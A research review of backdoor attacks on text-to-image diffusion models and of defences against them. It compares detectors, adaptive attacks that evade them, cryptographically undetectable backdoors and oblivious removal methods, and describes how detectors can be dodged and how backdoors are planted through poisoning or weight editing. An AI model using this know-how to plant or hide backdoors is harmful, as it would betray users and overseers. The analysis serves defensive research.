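| Rickrolling, second character | 67 | 16 | 71 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 43 | 34 | 7 |
| VillanDiffusion, placeholder "V" | 50 | 34 | 17 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 30 | 40 | 33 |
| Textual Inversion, placeholder "V" | 21 | 34 | 23 |

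Both comparisons find that T2IShield works well against Rickrolling, and that UFID works against VillanDiffusion but has no effect against Rickrolling. The small increases in some rows could be due to chance, since each figure is based on so few prompts.

Two evaluations of T2IShield on VillanDiffusion seem to disagree. SET's developers measured an AUROC of 96.1% for the covariance detector, but Chew and colleagues found that the trigger "latte coffee" still worked 95% of the time after T2IShield was applied. These results can both be right, because T2IShield also has to locate the trigger and edit it out after detecting it. Its search stops at one word, so the later stages probably failed on this two-word trigger. The result is worse than one would expect against an attack that T2IShield's own developers used.

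### Why existing attacks are an easy test

A test on existing attacks uses backdoors designed before the defence existed, or at least without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows how the defence works and can try to plant the backdoor so that whatever the detector measures stays within its normal range.

The difference matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Let A(a) be a detector's AUROC on attack a. A published comparison gives the lowest A(a) among, say, five attacks. The defender wants to know the lowest A(a) among all attacks that still produce the target reliably, and since the five belong to that larger set,

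min A(a) over all workable attacks ≤ min A(a) over the five tested.

SET's lowest AUROC, 83.4% on EvilEdit, is therefore at best an upper limit on its performance against an attacker determined to evade it. Testing it on more existing attacks gives a better estimate of its average performance, but those attacks may be no harder to detect than the ones already tested.

Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues developed IBA with the detectors of the time in mind, so it comes close to an adaptive test of T2IShield, but it is an existing attack for SET, which came later.

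SET's introduction lists "adaptive settings" among the conditions in which it beats competing methods. The April 2026 paper reports only the comparison on the five attacks and tests of SET's own configuration, with no experiment in adaptive settings. There appears to be no later version that adds one.

DAA was tested against an adaptive attack, a modified EvilEdit. Wang and colleagues infer from the modified attack's lower success rate that an attacker has to give up some success to gain stealth. That may be true of this variant, but they had no incentive to look for a better one. In a convincing adaptive test, another team would make many attempts and report the most successful. Chew and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on PEPPER to future work.

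### Does training on benign prompts solve the problem?

Some developers reply that a detector doesn't need attack samples if it learns what normal generation looks like. SET fits its sphere to benign prompts only and had the best average in its own comparison. Li and colleagues, a separate team, make the same case for NDDL. NDDL also looks for the trigger in a flagged prompt by replacing words with others that carry little meaning, so nobody has to supply the trigger in advance.

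Benign-only training keeps attack samples out of the classifier, and SET's scores vary less across attacks than its rivals' do. SET's lowest AUROC is 83.4%, while no rival's lowest is above 76.6%. But benign-only training can't be the whole explanation, because NaviT2I and UFID also set their thresholds from benign prompts, and their lowest scores were 54.9% and 13.7%.

What these detectors measure probably matters more than whether they were trained on attack samples. UFID checks for images that are too similar, and NaviT2I checks for a single word with too much influence. SET combines 125 measurements and can respond to changes in either direction, so an attack has fewer ways to evade detection. This breadth is an advantage, but a detector trained on attack samples could have it too.

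Known attacks still influence SET through the warning sign it relies on. The SET paper illustrates the effect of scaling with four backdoored models, and all four attacks reappear in its main test. SET has its lowest AUROC on the fifth attack in that test, EvilEdit. One attack is weak evidence, especially as EvilEdit is hard for most detectors, but we would expect this result if the sign were partly fitted to the other four.

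It would be fairer to choose SET's settings on some attacks and test it on others. Wang and colleagues did something similar for DAA, fitting it on a single attack and testing it on all five. DAA-S averaged an AUROC of about 90% when fitted on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, slightly higher than the 87.7% it reached when fitted on all five. When fitted on any of the other three, it transferred less well than the simpler DAA-I.

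So the transfer depended on which attack the developers started from. The 90% average also includes the attack used for fitting, and the warning sign still came from Rickrolling, so the figure does not quite measure performance on unknown attacks.

### Models without a U-Net

Defences can also be fitted to one type of model. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, another widely used family of image generators, replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, in which text tokens and image patches pass through the same attention layers. Most of the detectors would need redesigning for these models.

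SET measures layers in the U-Net's down and up blocks, which a diffusion transformer doesn't have. T2IShield and DAA use cross-attention maps. One can extract similar maps from a transformer, but each image position divides its attention among the words and the rest of the image, so the words' weights no longer add up to 1. The words' vectors also change from layer to layer, whereas the U-Net receives the same encoded prompt throughout. A pattern found in one kind of map might not appear in the other.

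DAA also assumes that the end-of-sequence token summarises the prompt, which may not hold in Stable Diffusion 3. That model uses a second kind of text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP. T5 reads in both directions, so any token can draw on the whole prompt.

There is little evidence on whether these defences transfer between models. NaviT2I transferred fairly well to Stable Diffusion 3.5 in Zhai and colleagues' tests, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of SET, DAA or PEPPER, or of any of these defences on FLUX. SET's abstract mentions diverse "model settings", but all its reported results are on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

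Wang and colleagues moved a Rickrolling text encoder into two other models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and a heavily retrained descendant called Realistic Vision. DAA-S kept its scores above 90% without being refitted, which is useful for the many custom versions that people share. But both models have the same U-Net design as the original.

PEPPER should be the easiest defence to move to a new model, because it changes only the prompt. Whether it would still work there depends on how far a backdoor spreads to related phrases in that model, which Chew and colleagues also leave to future work.

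### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Developers can keep fitting detectors to the latest attack, and attackers can keep designing around the latest detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) partly answered, for classifiers, whether either side can win for good. They proved that some backdoors are undetectable, assuming that certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

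In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that switches the decision to approval. The bank can run as many tests as it likes without learning that the key exists.

The proofs cover two kinds of defender, one of which can only submit inputs and see the answers. To hide a backdoor from this defender, the company can make any classifier respond to a digital signature that only the key holder can produce. The defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't help the bank create new ones either.

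The other defender can read every weight and all the training data. For this defender, the proof applies to much simpler models, such as random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and trains a simple classifier on the results. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers that determine the waves. To detect the tampering, the bank would have to solve a problem about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers think no efficient program can solve. A similar proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights.

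Text-to-image models are far from meeting these assumptions. They output images rather than one of two answers, their users type words instead of making tiny numerical changes, and their U-Nets have many layers that all change during training. The attacks in the tests above have no cryptographic protection. The theorem is also about detecting a backdoor in a model, so it doesn't rule out recognising a triggered input, which is what T2IShield, DAA and SET try to do.

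The result by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a universal test for certifying classifiers as clean. They conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept some risk, and they recommend looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on attackers who insert backdoors only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the backdoor works only if the model can learn that rule from the examples. In that case, a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or benign, can run the same training and learn the rule too.

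In symbols, S is the set of examples, Train is the attacker's training procedure, and B checks whether the resulting model shows the backdoor on input x. The defender's copy of the rule is

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

The defender's rule is wrong on exactly the inputs that the backdoor gets wrong. If the backdoor responds to 95% of triggered inputs and 2% of benign ones, the rule is wrong on 5% of triggered inputs and 2% of benign ones, or 3.5% of a balanced mix.

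Kaneko confirmed this pattern in experiments on four language models, but not on image generators. Of the text-to-image attacks, BadT2I is the closest match because it works through poisoned data. The proof doesn't cover EvilEdit, which edits the weights directly. The result also assumes that the defender has many triggered examples, so it doesn't help someone who has just downloaded a model and seen none. It does suggest that fitting a defence to examples of an attack is a sound way to deal with that attack, but the defence shouldn't be expected to work against others.

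### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the undetectability proofs, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that some backdoors can be removed even if nobody can detect them. The paper compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Imagine a program that adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. Someone wants to know 27 + 58 and suspects that the program is wrong on exactly that sum. They can pick a random number, say 41, and ask for three other results:

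1. 27 + 41 = 68
2. 58 − 41 = 17
3. 68 + 17 = 85

The random number cancels out, and the program never has to add 27 and 58 directly. If the errors are scattered at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with many new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake much less likely.

For a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function, the method picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest. It runs the model on those two and extrapolates linearly from their outputs to estimate the third. It repeats this with new random pairs and takes the median estimate. An attacker who has corrupted the output for one chosen input has little influence on the result, because the method runs the model on other inputs. Other versions handle polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.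 None of the versions needs access to the model's weights.

The guarantee depends on the task having this simple structure, which an attacker can't change. Image generation doesn't appear to have it, because a prompt has many acceptable pictures and nobody knows a rule for combining the pictures from random prompts into the one a user asked for.

The error bounds would be a problem too. In the basic linear version, the model's error on most inputs has to be 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer, where n is the number of values in the input. Stable Diffusion v1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 values, or 59,136 values, so the factor would be about 1.2 million. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave the search for more realistic cases to later work.

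A common way to protect a classifier is to query it on slightly altered copies of an input and combine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this fails against a backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of the input. PEPPER, a defence for image generators, seems to have had the same problem with "latte coffee", where the reworded prompts still set off the backdoor.
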